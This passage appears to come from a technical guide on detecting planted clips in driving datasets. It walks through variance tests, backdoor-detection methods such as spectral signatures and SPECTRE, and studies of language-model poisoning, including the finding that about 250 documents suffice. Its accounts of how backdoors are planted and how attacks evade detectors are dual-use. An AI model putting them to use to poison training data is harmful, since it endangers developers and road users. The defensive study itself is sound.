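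A test for low variance would have missed those mileages, because numbers spread evenly over 50,000 miles have a large standard deviation, about 14,400. Their distribution had the wrong shape. One measure of shape is kurtosis, which depends on how much of the data lies far from the average. *Do simple screening statistical tools help to detect reporting bias?* notes that a cheater who gets the average and variance right may still get the kurtosis wrong.

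Raw sensor values need other tests because software leaves patterns in the digits. For example, a car may log its speed in whole kilometres per hour, and a program may convert this to metres per second, rounded to one decimal place. Speeds of 1, 2, 3 and 4 km/h become 0.3, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.1. If every whole speed were equally common, 0 and 5 would each appear as the last digit half as often as any other digit. A terminal-digit test on a few thousand clips would then find very strong evidence of tampering in data nobody had tampered with.

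### Spread, noise and correlation in driving clips

*Central statistical monitoring in clinical trial management* describes how medical researchers compare the spread of each measurement, and the correlations between measurements, across the sites in a trial. An auditor of driving data could compare suppliers or vehicles in the same way.

The car does not slow down in the 250 planted clips, so an auditor can't measure when it brakes. The auditor can instead measure its speed as it reaches the vans, the sideways gap it leaves, and how far away the pedestrian is when first visible. The sizes of labelled objects may help too. Real vans come in many lengths, and annotators draw slightly different boxes around the same van. If 250 vans have only three different lengths, to the centimetre, they may come from a simulator with three van models, but automatic labelling that gives every van a standard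 size would look the same.

Sensor noise should not repeat. An accelerometer that takes 100 readings a second produces 1,000 in a ten-second clip, and subtracting a smoothed version of the signal leaves mostly noise. The correlation between the noise in two unrelated clips has a standard deviation of about 0.03, and the highest correlation among all 50 trillion pairs of clips would probably be only about 0.24. A correlation of 0.8 would suggest that someone had pasted one car's motion log under a different video. These figures assume that each noise value is independent of the last. Engine vibration breaks that assumption, so the auditor should first measure how strongly genuine clips from different cars correlate.

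Simulated and scripted clips may have the right spread in each measurement but the wrong relationships between measurements. In real traffic, people tend to leave longer gaps at higher speeds. A script that draws speed and gap independently will produce no correlation on average. If the correlation in genuine clips is 0.6, a correlation of zero in 30 clips would be about 3.6 standard errors too low, and a difference that large would arise by chance about once in 3,000 samples. A simulator can also make a relationship too exact. When a car turns, its sideways acceleration equals its speed multiplied by its rate of turn. A real sensor also measures part of gravity when the car's body leans, about 0.34 m/s² for a lean of two degrees. A simple simulator that leaves out the lean will produce acceleration figures that fit the formula better than a real car's.

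Because these measurements are related, an auditor can't just multiply their p-values. If every car in a group travels at the same speed, the similar gaps between them are partly a result of that and not separate evidence. Proschan and Shaw (2020), in *Diagnosing fraudulent baseline data in clinical trials*, confirmed mathematically that proving data inconsistent with chance is extremely difficult without knowing how the variables correlate.

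### Working through a variance test

For a different example, imagine 30 clips from one supplier in which a car brakes for a pedestrian. Braking onset is the time from the pedestrian's appearance to the first touch of the brake. In comparable genuine clips it has a standard deviation of 0.6 seconds, but in these 30 the standard deviation is 0.2. The test statistic is:

χ² = (n − 1) s² / σ² = 29 × 0.2² / 0.6² = 3.2

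Here n is the number of clips, s is the standard deviation of their braking onsets and σ is the usual standard deviation. If braking onset follows a normal distribution and the clips are independent, this statistic follows a chi-square distribution with 29 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of clips, and has an average of 29. Under these assumptions, the probability of a value of 3.2 or less is about 7 in 10 billion.

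That figure is very sensitive to the assumptions behind it:

| Situation | Probability of so little spread |
|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 7 in 10 billion |
| The 30 clips show only 12 separate events | 1 in 7,000 |
| The normal spread on this kind of street is 0.3 seconds | 1 in 230 |
| Most drivers brake at similar times and a few at very different ones | more than 1 in 10 |

In the second row, overlapping cuts repeat the same events, so the auditor has 12 independent measurements instead of 30. The third row shows the effect of a poor baseline. A standard deviation of 0.6 seconds may be right for a whole city but too high for one supplier's drivers on one type of road. Automatic emergency braking could reduce the spread further because it applies the brakes by a fixed rule.

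In the last row, 95% of drivers have a standard deviation of 0.2 seconds and the other 5% brake so much earlier or later that the overall figure is 0.6. About a fifth of random samples of 30 will contain nobody from the second group, and roughly half of those will have a standard deviation of 0.2 or less. The auditor can avoid this problem by resampling, which means drawing 30 genuine clips at random from comparable scenes, calculating their standard deviation, and repeating this many thousands of times. Simonsohn did much the same once he had the raw data from the hot-sauce paper, and the probability changed only from 0.00015 to 0.00011.

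The test also loses power quickly when a group contains genuine clips. If 270 genuine clips with the same average join the 30, the standard deviation of the whole group rises to 0.57 seconds, and a spread that low has a probability of about 1 in 7. Hujoel and Hujoel (2026), in *Unusual outcome variances as a method to identify potentially problematic clinical trials*, found a similar weakness in simulated diabetes trials. They replaced the worst half of one group's results with copies of its best result. With 250 patients in each group, their variance test flagged only 10.5% of these trials, compared with 85.4% when they replaced nine-tenths of the results.

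Hujoel and Hujoel also applied the test to 226 real trials and flagged 19, of which 18 had at least one other questionable feature. The most common was an unsuitable or unreported statistical test, which is much less serious than fraud. They say a flag is only a reason to look more closely.

### Groups chosen for their likeness

The test result is meaningless if the auditor grouped the 30 clips because they looked alike. If the grouping software used braking onset, even indirectly, the low variation comes from the grouping.

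Even slight selection can cause this. Clips whose braking onsets all fall within 0.7 seconds of each other have a standard deviation of about 0.2 seconds. If the standard deviation among genuine clips is 0.6 seconds, the middle 0.7 seconds of the distribution contains 44% of them. An auditor could therefore form thousands of groups of 30 genuine clips that would each appear to have a probability of 7 in 10 billion.

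The auditor can avoid the trap by testing a variable that was not used to group the clips. If software grouped the clips by how the street looks, their braking onsets can still provide evidence. But the tested variable should not depend strongly on the variables used for grouping. If software grouped the clips by speed, and braking onset has a correlation of 0.8 with speed, the braking onsets of genuine clips at the same speed would have a standard deviation of only 0.36 seconds. The probability that 30 genuine clips would vary so little would then be about 1 in 8,000. A fair baseline is a set of genuine clips that match the group in speed.

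The other remedy is to test fresh data. Simonsohn tested the hot-sauce figures because they had looked too similar to him, and he worried that this made his p-value unreliable. He therefore checked other papers by the same researchers, which he found by searching for related work, without first checking whether their numbers looked alike. In one of them, which described three relevant experiments, the standard deviations were again too similar, and the probability of this happening by chance was below 1 in 58 billion. An auditor could likewise test other clips from the same supplier or vehicle, but selecting them because they resemble the suspicious group would make the p-value unreliable again.

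If neither remedy is possible, the auditor can run the whole grouping process on data known to be clean and compare how tight the groups are in the two datasets. As with the scan statistic, the comparison is fair because both datasets go through the same search.

### Forgeries built from genuine measurements

All these tests depend on the forger getting the variation wrong, but a forger who starts from real measurements may get it right. In medicine, *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* warns that fabricated patient records can be statistically plausible and raise no automatic alarm.

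Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, measured the problem in neural network training logs. Their software recorded summary statistics at every training step, such as the model's error and the average size of the changes to its weights. To forge a log, they trained a network for only part of the run, then filled in the rest by repeating the statistics from the last real pass through the data with a little random noise added.

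Given one fabricated run and one honest run at random, three anomaly detectors rated the fabricated one as more anomalous at most 56% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. One of these detectors rated runs with corrupted labels as more anomalous than honest runs 98% to 100% of the time on two of the three types of network, so it was not simply a bad detector. A separate check for repeated passages never raised an alarm because the added noise hid the repetition.

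SciCheck therefore also reruns some of the training. The researcher saves the network's numbers at the start and end of every 50-step segment and publishes a hash of them, which prevents later changes. A second researcher then picks segments at random, reruns each from its saved starting point and compares the results. A segment that nobody actually computed will not match. If a share s of the segments is fake and the second researcher checks k of them, the chance of missing every fake is at most:

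(1 − s)^k

If 10% of a run is fabricated, ten checks have a 35% chance of missing it. In the experiments, between 31% and 49% of such runs passed, depending on the type of network, and none passed when half the run was fabricated. Using 29 checks would catch at least 95% of runs in which a tenth was fake. The method is much weaker against small changes, with only a 1.5% to 12% chance of detecting tampering in a single segment. Nguyen and colleagues used small networks, with at most 500,000 adjustable parameters, and did not test forged records designed to survive a rerun.

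SciCheck verifies training runs, and an auditor can't rerun the traffic recorded in a driving clip. But the auditor could still use random sampling, by waiting until a delivery is final and then asking the supplier for the original sensor files behind a few randomly chosen clips. If the supplier delivered about 1,225 dusk clips, including all 250 planted ones, ten random requests among them would miss every planted clip about 10% of the time. If the auditor sampled from all of that supplier's million clips, a 95% chance of finding at least one planted clip would require about 12,000 requests. If the attacker staged the scenes with a real car, the original files would exist and match the clips, so this check would not detect them.

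## Finding clusters in the features a neural network computes

The tests so far use quantities that an auditor can name, such as braking time or the interval between uploads. Planted clips may share a trait that nobody thought to measure. That trait may still show up in the clips' features, which are the numbers a neural network computes for each clip, including embeddings. The methods below examine how the features of a whole group of clips are spread out, rather than comparing embeddings two at a time as the search for near-copies did.

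Most of these methods come from research on backdoors, which are faults that a model shows only when a particular cue, called the trigger, is present. (These triggers are unrelated to the recording triggers in a vehicle's software.) In a typical experiment, researchers paste a small mark onto pictures of one kind, label them as another kind, and train an image classifier on the result. The classifier sorts ordinary pictures correctly but gives the wrong answer when the mark appears.

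### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, proposed an early way to find the altered pictures. In one of their examples, a stop sign with a paper note stuck to it carries the label "speed limit". The network learns to call it a speed-limit sign, but for a different reason than with a real one, because it relies on the stop sign and the note together. That difference should appear in the activations, the numbers that the network's neurons put out. The method has five steps:

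1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Run every training picture through it and save the activations of the last hidden layer, just before the answer.
3. Separate the pictures by label and handle each label on its own.
4. Reduce each picture's activations to ten numbers with independent component analysis, which looks for directions that vary independently of one another.
5. Split the pictures into two clusters with k-means.

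K-means returns two clusters whether or not anyone planted anything, so the auditor needs a rule for deciding whether one of them holds planted pictures. Chen and colleagues compared the clusters' sizes. Clean classes split fairly evenly, at worst 70 to 30, while a class with 15% planted pictures usually split 85 to 15. They also tested the silhouette score, which measures how much closer each picture lies to its own cluster than to the other. The score was less reliable, and one class of road signs got 0.09 both with and without planted pictures.

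The most effective rule was to remove a cluster, retrain the network on everything else, and use the new network to label the removed pictures. Let l be the number that get the label they already had, and p the number that get the most common other label. The cluster is suspicious if l/p is below 1. The new network still recognises genuine speed-limit signs, but it has not learned to label stop signs as speed-limit signs.

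In a set of handwritten digits where 10% of each class was planted, clustering the network's features separated planted from genuine pictures with 99.97% accuracy. Clustering the raw pixels was only 58.6% accurate. On road signs cut from video filmed in a moving car, clustering the features produced no errors when planted pictures made up 15% or 33% of a class. Accuracy on the digits stayed at about 99.9% when the researchers merged 7, 8 and 9 into one class.

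Later results were less encouraging. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), planted and genuine pictures do not separate well when the trigger is subtle, such as one altered pixel. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) tested the silhouette score on sets of pictures with and without triggers. The scores overlapped, and many clean sets scored higher than sets with triggers. This test was harder because the networks had never learned the triggers from planted data.

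### Spectral signatures

A planted group can also stretch a class in one direction. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, based a test on this. It again starts with a network trained on the suspect data and handles each label separately. The software averages the features of all pictures with that label and subtracts the average from each picture, which centres the data on zero. It then finds v, the direction in which the centred features vary most, and scores picture i by how far it lies along that direction:

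τ_i = [(R_i − R̄) · v]²

R_i is the picture's list of features and R̄ is the average for its label. Suppose there are only two features, the average is (1, 2), the direction v is (0.6, 0.8) and a picture has features (4, 6). The centred features are (3, 4), the distance along v is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5, and the score is 5² = 25. Because the distance is squared, the test works whichever side of the average the planted pictures lie on.

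The user must supply an upper limit on the number of planted pictures. The software removes the highest-scoring pictures from each class, 1.5 times as many as that limit, then retrains the network from scratch.

Tran and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures with ten classes of 5,000 training pictures each. They planted 250 or 500 pictures in one class. In many runs the method removed every planted picture. In the worst run they report, 57 of 250 remained, but retraining cut the attack's success rate from 74.2% to 2.0%, close to the 1.2% that ordinary errors produce in a network trained on clean data. The same calculation on raw pixels did not work. Combining cats and dogs into one class of "pets" made the class more varied but barely weakened the test.

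These are good results, but the class had at least one planted picture for every 20 genuine ones, and the researchers knew how many they had planted. Seven years later, *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) was still adjusting the method, this time for models that process computer code. Every attack it tried succeeded 100% of the time with just 1% of the training data planted.

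### How SPECTRE handles ordinary variation

Ordinary differences between clips can make the spectral test flag the wrong ones. Suppose wet and dry streets make the dusk clips vary along one direction with a variance of 25, while planted clips raise the variance along another direction from 1 to 3.4. The test scores clips along the direction of greatest variance, so clips of the wettest and driest streets will get the highest scores.

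*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) deals with this by whitening the features, which means rescaling them so that ordinary data has a variance of 1 in every direction. It uses robust estimates of the average and the covariance (the table of how features vary together) that a small group of unusual points has little effect on. Ordinary estimates would include the variance that the planted clips add, so whitening would shrink their direction from 3.4 to 1 as well and erase the signal. With the robust estimates, the weather direction has a variance of about 1 after whitening and the planted direction still has about 3.4, so the planted direction stands out.

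*Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (2019) describes one kind of robust estimation. Software finds the direction of greatest variance, discards points that lie unusually far along it, and repeats both steps on the remaining points until no direction has an unusually large variance.

The same paper is the source of SPECTRE's score, called the quantum entropy or QUE score:

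τ_i = (X_i − μ)ᵀ U (X_i − μ)

X_i is the list of features for example i, and μ is the average. U is a table of weights that gives more weight to directions with high variance, and a setting controls how much more. At one extreme, the score is the squared distance from the average. At the other, it depends only on the direction with the highest variance, as in spectral signatures. A value in between suits planted clips from several different scenes, which may stretch the data in several directions. The user then removes the highest-scoring examples and retrains.

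Hayase and colleagues reported that SPECTRE completely removed the backdoor whenever the standard attacks they tested succeeded, even where earlier methods could not. Later studies found attacks that SPECTRE only partly weakens or barely affects.

### Why 250 clips vanish among 10 million

In the running example, planted clips make up 0.0025% of the dataset, a far smaller share than in those experiments. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the network computes 768 features per clip, and each varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. The planted clips form a group whose centre lies 10 standard deviations from the ordinary average. In their appendix, Tran and colleagues derive how much variance such a group adds along the line between the two centres:

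added variance = ε(1 − ε)Δ²

Here ε is the planted share and Δ is the distance. For 250 clips in 10 million, ε is 0.000025 and the added variance is about 0.0025.

Chance also makes some directions look more variable than others. With d features and n clips, random-matrix theory gives a threshold of √(d/n) for the variance that the planted group adds. If the added variance is below this threshold, the top direction in a large dataset is almost unrelated to the planted group, and the test fails.

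| | Whole dataset | Dusk scenes only |
|---|---|---|
| Clips | 10 million | 10,000 |
| Planted share | 0.0025% | 2.5% |
| Added variance | 0.0025 | 2.4 |
| Detection threshold | 0.009 | 0.28 |

The signal from the 250 planted clips is less than a third of the threshold in the whole dataset, but almost nine times the threshold among the dusk scenes. Within the dusk scenes, the largest variance would be about 3.5, compared with 1.6 from noise alone, and the planted clips would have an average score of about 92, compared with about 1 for the others.

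Measuring each clip's distance from the average would not make the search of the whole dataset work. Noise in 768 features puts an ordinary clip about 27.7 units from the average. A typical planted clip would be about 29.5 units away, but nearly 70,000 ordinary clips would be even farther.

K-means has a similar problem when it runs on the raw features, because it looks for the split that most reduces the squared distances within clusters. Separating the planted clips reduces the average squared distance by the same ε(1 − ε)Δ², while cutting the ordinary clips in half along any one feature reduces it by about 0.64. Among the dusk scenes, separating the planted clips gives the larger reduction, 2.4, so the clusters separate planted from ordinary. In the whole dataset, it gives a reduction of only 0.0025, so k-means chooses a split that doesn't distinguish planted clips from ordinary ones.

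An auditor should therefore run these tests within groups of similar scenes. Under the same assumptions, the spectral test could detect 250 planted clips in a group of up to about 810,000. It could detect as few as 28 in a group of 10,000, but would need almost 900 in the whole dataset of 10 million. Testing a thousand groups of 10,000 takes little computing, though the auditor must correct for running a thousand tests. A poor choice of groups can hide the planted clips. If the auditor divided the data by city and the attacker had spread the 250 clips over ten cities, each group of 10,000 might contain only 25 of them, slightly too few to detect.

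Some real features vary far more than others, and many are correlated. SPECTRE's whitening can only partly correct this. Overlapping cuts also reduce the number of independent clips. If the 10,000 dusk clips were equivalent to only 2,000 independent ones, the threshold would rise to 0.62.

The distance of 10 is the most doubtful assumption. At a distance of 3, the planted clips would add only 0.22 to the variance and be undetectable even among the dusk scenes. Clips that an attacker filmed in many places may not form one compact group, and the features of a general-purpose network may not capture the only thing wrong with them, the car's failure to slow down. The proof by Tran and colleagues requires the squared distance, Δ², to be at least 6/ε when the noise has unit variance, which means a distance of 15.5 for the dusk scenes and 490 for the whole dataset. The test can work at shorter distances,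 but the proof does not guarantee that it will.

### Choosing features that the suspect labels could not distort

Activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE usually examine a network trained on the suspect data. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) measured how much this harms detection, using an attack called FLIP that changes labels but not images.

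FLIP first trains networks on a copy of the data with a conventional backdoor and records how their weights change. It then searches for labels that would make a network's weights change in the same way when it trains on the unaltered pictures. Finally, it changes the labels where the search most strongly favours a wrong class. After FLIP changed 1,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 labels (3%), a network trained on the data classified 99.7% of truck pictures with a faint wave pattern as deer.

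One of Dey and Islam's tests finds the 20 pictures with the most similar features and calculates what share of them have a different label. They kept this test the same and changed only the network that supplied the features. To compare the results they used AUROC, the chance that a test rates a randomly chosen bad example as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For an attack meant to turn dogs into cats, the results were:

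| Source of the features | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Network trained on the altered labels | 0.546 |
| DINOv2, a public network that never saw the labels | 0.967 |
| Same design as the first network, trained on correct labels | 0.995 |

The last row is only a control, because it requires the correct labels, which an auditor wouldn't have. It rules out the explanation that this kind of network produces poor features. The features became nearly useless because the network had adjusted them to fit the altered labels.

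Another test compares each picture's features with the average features of every class and flags the picture if it is closer to another class's average than to its own. Changed labels also distort these averages, so Dey and Islam dropped the 20% of pictures in each class furthest from the class average and recalculated. They deleted the flagged pictures, trained a new network on the rest, and compared the outcome with SPECTRE's. SPECTRE used the features of the network trained on altered labels, as its designers intended.

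| Attack | Method | Pictures deleted | Accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | None | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| | SPECTRE | 10,000 (20%) | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| | Class averages | 2,981 (6%) | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dog to cat | None | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| | SPECTRE | 10,000 (20%) | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| | Class averages | 2,728 (5%) | 91.9% | 24.3% |

The comparison seems fair to SPECTRE, because its truck-to-deer result came close to the one FLIP's creators published. Dey and Islam at first ranked SPECTRE's scores across all ten classes, which made it look much worse. For the dog-to-cat attack, deleting the 2,728 top-ranked pictures overall removed 23% of the changed labels, while deleting the same number from the affected class alone removed 80%. SPECTRE measures covariance separately in each class, so its scores are not comparable between classes. A driving auditor who tests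 scenario groups separately should also rank clips within each group.

Independent features help tests that compare an example with its label, but they made activation clustering worse. Within the class "cat", its AUROC was 0.903 on the network trained on altered labels and 0.122 on DINOv2. Activation clustering ignores labels and looks for a separate cluster, which forms because the network has learned the attack. DINOv2 had not learned the attack, so there was no such cluster.

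### Why a better detection score can leave a worse model

Dey and Islam also had several tests delete the same number of pictures and then trained a new network after each. For the dog-to-cat attack, all using DINOv2 features, the results were:

| Test | AUROC | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Share of neighbours with another label | 0.967 | 53.6% |
| Neighbours weighted by similarity | 0.971 | 56.9% |
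| Confident Learning | 0.959 | 67.3% |
| Class averages | 0.951 | 25.7% |

Confident Learning, a published method for finding mislabelled data, had a higher AUROC than class averages but left more than twice as much of the attack in place. AUROC depends on the ranking of all 50,000 pictures, most of which are easy to recognise as clean. Only the 2,728 highest-ranked pictures are deleted, and among those Confident Learning found roughly half as many of the changed labels as class averages did. Its AUROC was misleadingly high for two of the four attacks. The gap between the two neighbour tests is weaker evidence because results can vary by two or three points between training runs.

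Finding more of the changed labels also stopped helping beyond a certain point. When the attacker chose which labels to change so as to evade the class-average test, one audit found 45.0% of the changed labels and another found 28.4%. After retraining, the attack's success differed between the two by only about two percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. The class-average test was also easy to evade, finding only 1.4% of these changed labels, while the cruder neighbour test found 58.5%.

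Whether an audit works may depend on how much the classes overlap. Dey and Islam counted the pictures that an attacker could relabel without the new label differing from those of most neighbouring pictures. No truck could be relabelled as a deer this way, and the audit removed that attack completely. For the other three attacks, 72, 82 and 265 pictures could be relabelled this way, and about a quarter of each attack remained. The pattern is plausible, but it rests on a single attack with a count of zero.

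The researchers tested only four pairs of classes, one kind of network and one share of changed labels, all on CIFAR-10's pictures, which are just 32 pixels across. They also tried a second trigger but drew no conclusions from it, because it succeeded only 32.4% of the time, compared with 99.9% in the original work on FLIP. DINOv2 was already very good at telling CIFAR-10's classes apart, but it might do worse on driving scenes, where two clips can look alike while the cars behave differently.

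An auditor could adapt the neighbour test by treating the car's response as the label. For each clip, software would find similar scenes and check whether the cars in them slowed down. But 250 planted clips that closely resemble each other would pass this test, because each one's 20 nearest neighbours would all be planted clips in which the car also keeps its speed. The test would have to compare at least 499 neighbours before more than half could have a different label.

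### Starting from a few verified examples

A reviewer who draws 100 clips from the dusk scenes should see two or three of the planted ones. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) show in *SAGE* how useful a couple of confirmed examples can be. They tested attacks that slightly alter a picture and leave its label correct. The planted clips also have correct labels.

SAGE needs 22 verified pictures from CIFAR-10, made up of two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two planted ones. A separate network, trained on a different set of pictures, computes the features. For each unverified picture i, the software calculates its similarity s_ij to every verified picture j, then takes a weighted vote:

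g_i = Σ_j exp(τ s_ij) g_j / Σ_j exp(τ s_ij)

g_j is 1 for a planted picture and 0 for a clean one, and τ controls how much more the closest matches count. The software removes a picture if g_i is at least 0.5. For example, suppose τ is 13 and a picture has a similarity of 0.9 to both planted examples. If its similarity to all 20 clean ones is 0.6, the result is 0.83 and the software removes it. If that similarity is 0.75, the result is 0.41 and the picture stays.

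Han and colleagues first tested SAGE on three attacks, each designed to make the network misclassify one chosen picture. Each attack used 500 planted pictures. SAGE found between 480 and 500 of them on average, and the attacks then succeeded at most 5% of the time. On Tiny ImageNet, a larger collection with 200 classes, SAGE found only 126 of 250 planted pictures, but this still cut the attack's success rate from 30% to 10%.

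Backdoors were harder to remove:

| Attack | No defence | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91% | 4% | 12% | 13% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 90% | 89% | 90% | 27% |
| Wicked-Blended | 94% | 94% | 56% | 46% |
| Wicked-SIG | 94% | 94% | 76% | 34% |

The figures are the attacks' success rates after each defence. The three Wicked attacks carefully select which pictures to alter, and activation clustering had almost no effect on them. SAGE did better, but unlike the other methods, it had two confirmed planted examples to work from.

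In the CIFAR-10 tests against the single-picture attacks, SAGE removed an average of 272 to 506 clean pictures, or 0.6% to 1% of all clean pictures. At those rates, it would flag roughly 55,000 to 100,000 clean clips in a dataset of 10 million, but only about 50 to 100 among the dusk scenes. The number of clean pictures removed rose to about 1,500 to 2,200 when the verified clean examples did not cover all classes evenly. For driving data, the verified clips should therefore include cars that correctly kept their speed as well as cars that slowed down.

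The method assumes that unverified planted examples resemble the verified ones. Han and colleagues did not test it on more varied planted examples, which an attacker could make, or on a verified set containing mistakes. Such mistakes are likely in driving data, because a clip of an honest but careless driver may look exactly like a planted one.

### Scanning activations for unusual groups

The scan statistic described earlier counts clips with named attributes, but a similar search can work on activations. A non-parametric scan does this without assuming that the activations follow a particular distribution. For each clip, the software compares each feature's activation with that feature's activations in a set of trusted clips. If only 1% of the trusted clips have a value at least as high, the p-value is 0.01. The software then looks for a set of clips and a set of features that together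 have more low p-values than expected.

In innocent data, about 1% of p-values should be 0.01 or lower. If a selection contains N p-values and a share x of them are that low, the Berk–Jones score measures the excess:

N [x log(x/0.01) + (1 − x) log((1 − x)/0.99)]

Suppose the planted clips differ from the rest in only 20 of 768 features, by about 2.2 standard deviations in each, so that their overall distance is again 10. Of the 5,000 p-values for these clips and features, about 2,300 would be 0.01 or lower, compared with 50 expected by chance, and the score would be about 7,300. The software can use the same shortcut as for counts, sorting first the clips and then the features by their share of low p-values.

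A high score may mean little, because the software selects the most unusual clips. Among 10,000 clips without planted data, selecting every clip with at least one low p-value in a given set of 20 features produces a score of about 1,800. The planted group would score well above this. Among 10 million clips, the score without planted data would be about 1.8 million and the planted group would no longer stand out, so this search also needs scenario groups. Activations are also correlated, which can raise scores on clean data further, so auditors should again set the threshold from scans of trusted data of the same size.

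A scan has an advantage over a spectral test if the planted clips differ from normal clips in only a few features, because it can ignore the other features. But the scan needs trusted clips, and an attacker who has contaminated the trusted clips can make the planted clips look normal.

### Problems with detectors that rely on training

*Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?*, a 2025 security conference paper by Gao, Peng and colleagues, reviews methods that look for planted examples in training data. It reports that most of them need a reserve of clean data, and that all but one are sensitive to the share of planted examples. The exception, ASSET, compares how well a network fits clean data with how well it fits the suspect data. ASSET also needs clean data, and it raises many false alarms when nothing has been planted.

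Gao and colleagues also judged activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE ineffective against partial backdoors, whose trigger works only on certain kinds of input. Training on the planted driving clips would probably create a similar backdoor, since the vans are supposed to affect the model's behavior only when a person steps out between them.

Another problem for driving is that all the earlier methods they reviewed work only on classifiers. A driving model predicts a path, which the auditor would have to turn into classes. Of the 2,000 clips in which a person steps out between vans, the car does not slow down in 270, and 250 of those are planted. If the auditor made "does not slow down" a class, planted clips would make up 93% of it. Activation clustering usually treats the smaller cluster as the planted one, so it could flag the 20 genuine clips instead. The auditor can avoid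 this by grouping clips by scene and ignoring the car's response.

Gao and colleagues propose Telltale, a method that does not need classes. It records the model's error on each training example every time the model sees it, and keeps only the part of the record after training has settled. A second network compresses the record, and a Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into slow and fast waves, makes the differences between records clearer. Telltale then searches for an unusual cluster without assuming that one exists.

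In the reported experiments, Telltale found at least 95.52% of planted examples and wrongly flagged no more than 0.61% of innocent ones. It also succeeded in reported tests on regression, the prediction of numbers, which is closer to planning a path. A false-alarm rate of 0.61% would still mean wrongly flagging about 61,000 innocent clips in a dataset of 10 million. Telltale also needs a long training record. In one set of tests, the network went through the data 120 times, and Telltale used roughly the last 25 to 35 passes. A developer who shows each clip to a driving model only a few times would have too little to analyse.

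Chen and colleagues' road-sign test is the closest of these experiments to driving. The pictures came from a real car's camera, but the researchers cut out the signs and shrank them to 32 pixels across, so the network's input contained no traffic and it did not set a speed. Most of the other results come from CIFAR-10, a set of single pictures of animals and vehicles. These results do not show whether clips of a car failing to slow down would form a cluster in a model that plans a path.

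## How much planted data it takes to change a model

Whether these tests are good enough depends on how few planted clips can do harm. An attacker who needs to plant 1% of a 10-million-clip dataset must get 100,000 clips past the developer, and a modest audit should detect them. An attacker who needs only 250 clips could film each one separately. Most earlier research on poisoning language models assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, which implies that attacks get harder as datasets grow.

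### The number of planted documents in language models

In October 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), the AI developer Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained language models from scratch in four sizes, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Each model normally received about 20 tokens, or pieces of text, per parameter, so the largest trained on 260 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the smallest.

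The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random through the training text. They also trained the two smaller model sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. They trained every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

The planted documents were meant to create a simple backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a certain phrase and write normally otherwise. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. They considered the attack successful if the phrase raised perplexity by more than 50, enough to garble the text noticeably. The attack failed with 100 planted documents, but with 250 the increase was above 200 at every model size by the end of training.

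The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the usual training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, yet the attack worked about equally well on both. Models of different sizes also developed the backdoor after processing a similar number of planted documents.

Smaller experiments gave similar results. The researchers taught a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a certain phrase. They varied the planted share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, but success depended mainly on how many planted examples the model had processed. They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset. In those experiments, the backdoor made the model answer harmful requests, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on its success.

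This is strong evidence against judging the danger by the percentage of planted data alone, but 250 is not a universal threshold. The main experiment tested only three amounts of planted data, so the minimum for that behaviour could lie anywhere between 100 and 250. Souly and colleagues also cite earlier work in which 100 planted fine-tuning examples were enough to make a model respond negatively to chosen phrases. A thousandfold increase in dataset size would be well outside the range they tested.

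### Why driving may be different

Gibberish is easy to learn because any nonsense will do. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more planted data. A driving model would also have to recognise a more complicated cue than a fixed phrase, because parked vans and pedestrians look different in every street. But the harmful response in the running example is to drive straight on at a steady speed, which the model already does most of the time.

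Genuine clips that contradict the planted ones are probably a bigger difference. A backdoor phrase can be so rare that clean text almost never contains it, in which case more clean text does little to weaken the association. People really do step out between parked vans, however, and the running example has 1,730 genuine clips in which the car slows down for them. If the dataset grew and the mix of genuine scenes stayed the same, the planted clips would make up a smaller share of these events:

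| Clips in the dataset | Genuine clips of the event | Planted clips | Share in which the car does not slow down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 175 | 250 | 59% |
| 10 million | 1,750 | 250 | 13.5% |
| 100 million | 17,500 | 250 | 2.5% |

If a model learned only how often drivers slow down, the planted clips would affect it much less in the largest dataset than in the smallest. But if all the planted clips shared a detail that the genuine ones lacked, the model could learn to respond to that detail. Additional genuine clips would then do little to correct it, and the language-model result would be a better guide.

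Some poisoning attacks on language models do depend on the share of the data that is planted. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that 2,000 planted examples in a fine-tuning set of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in a set of 10,000, a share of 40% in both cases. Their attack aimed to change a model's general attitude to a subject, so clean examples may have diluted it, as genuine braking clips would dilute planted ones. Whether the number or the share of planted examples matters more may therefore depend on how much of the clean data contradicts them.

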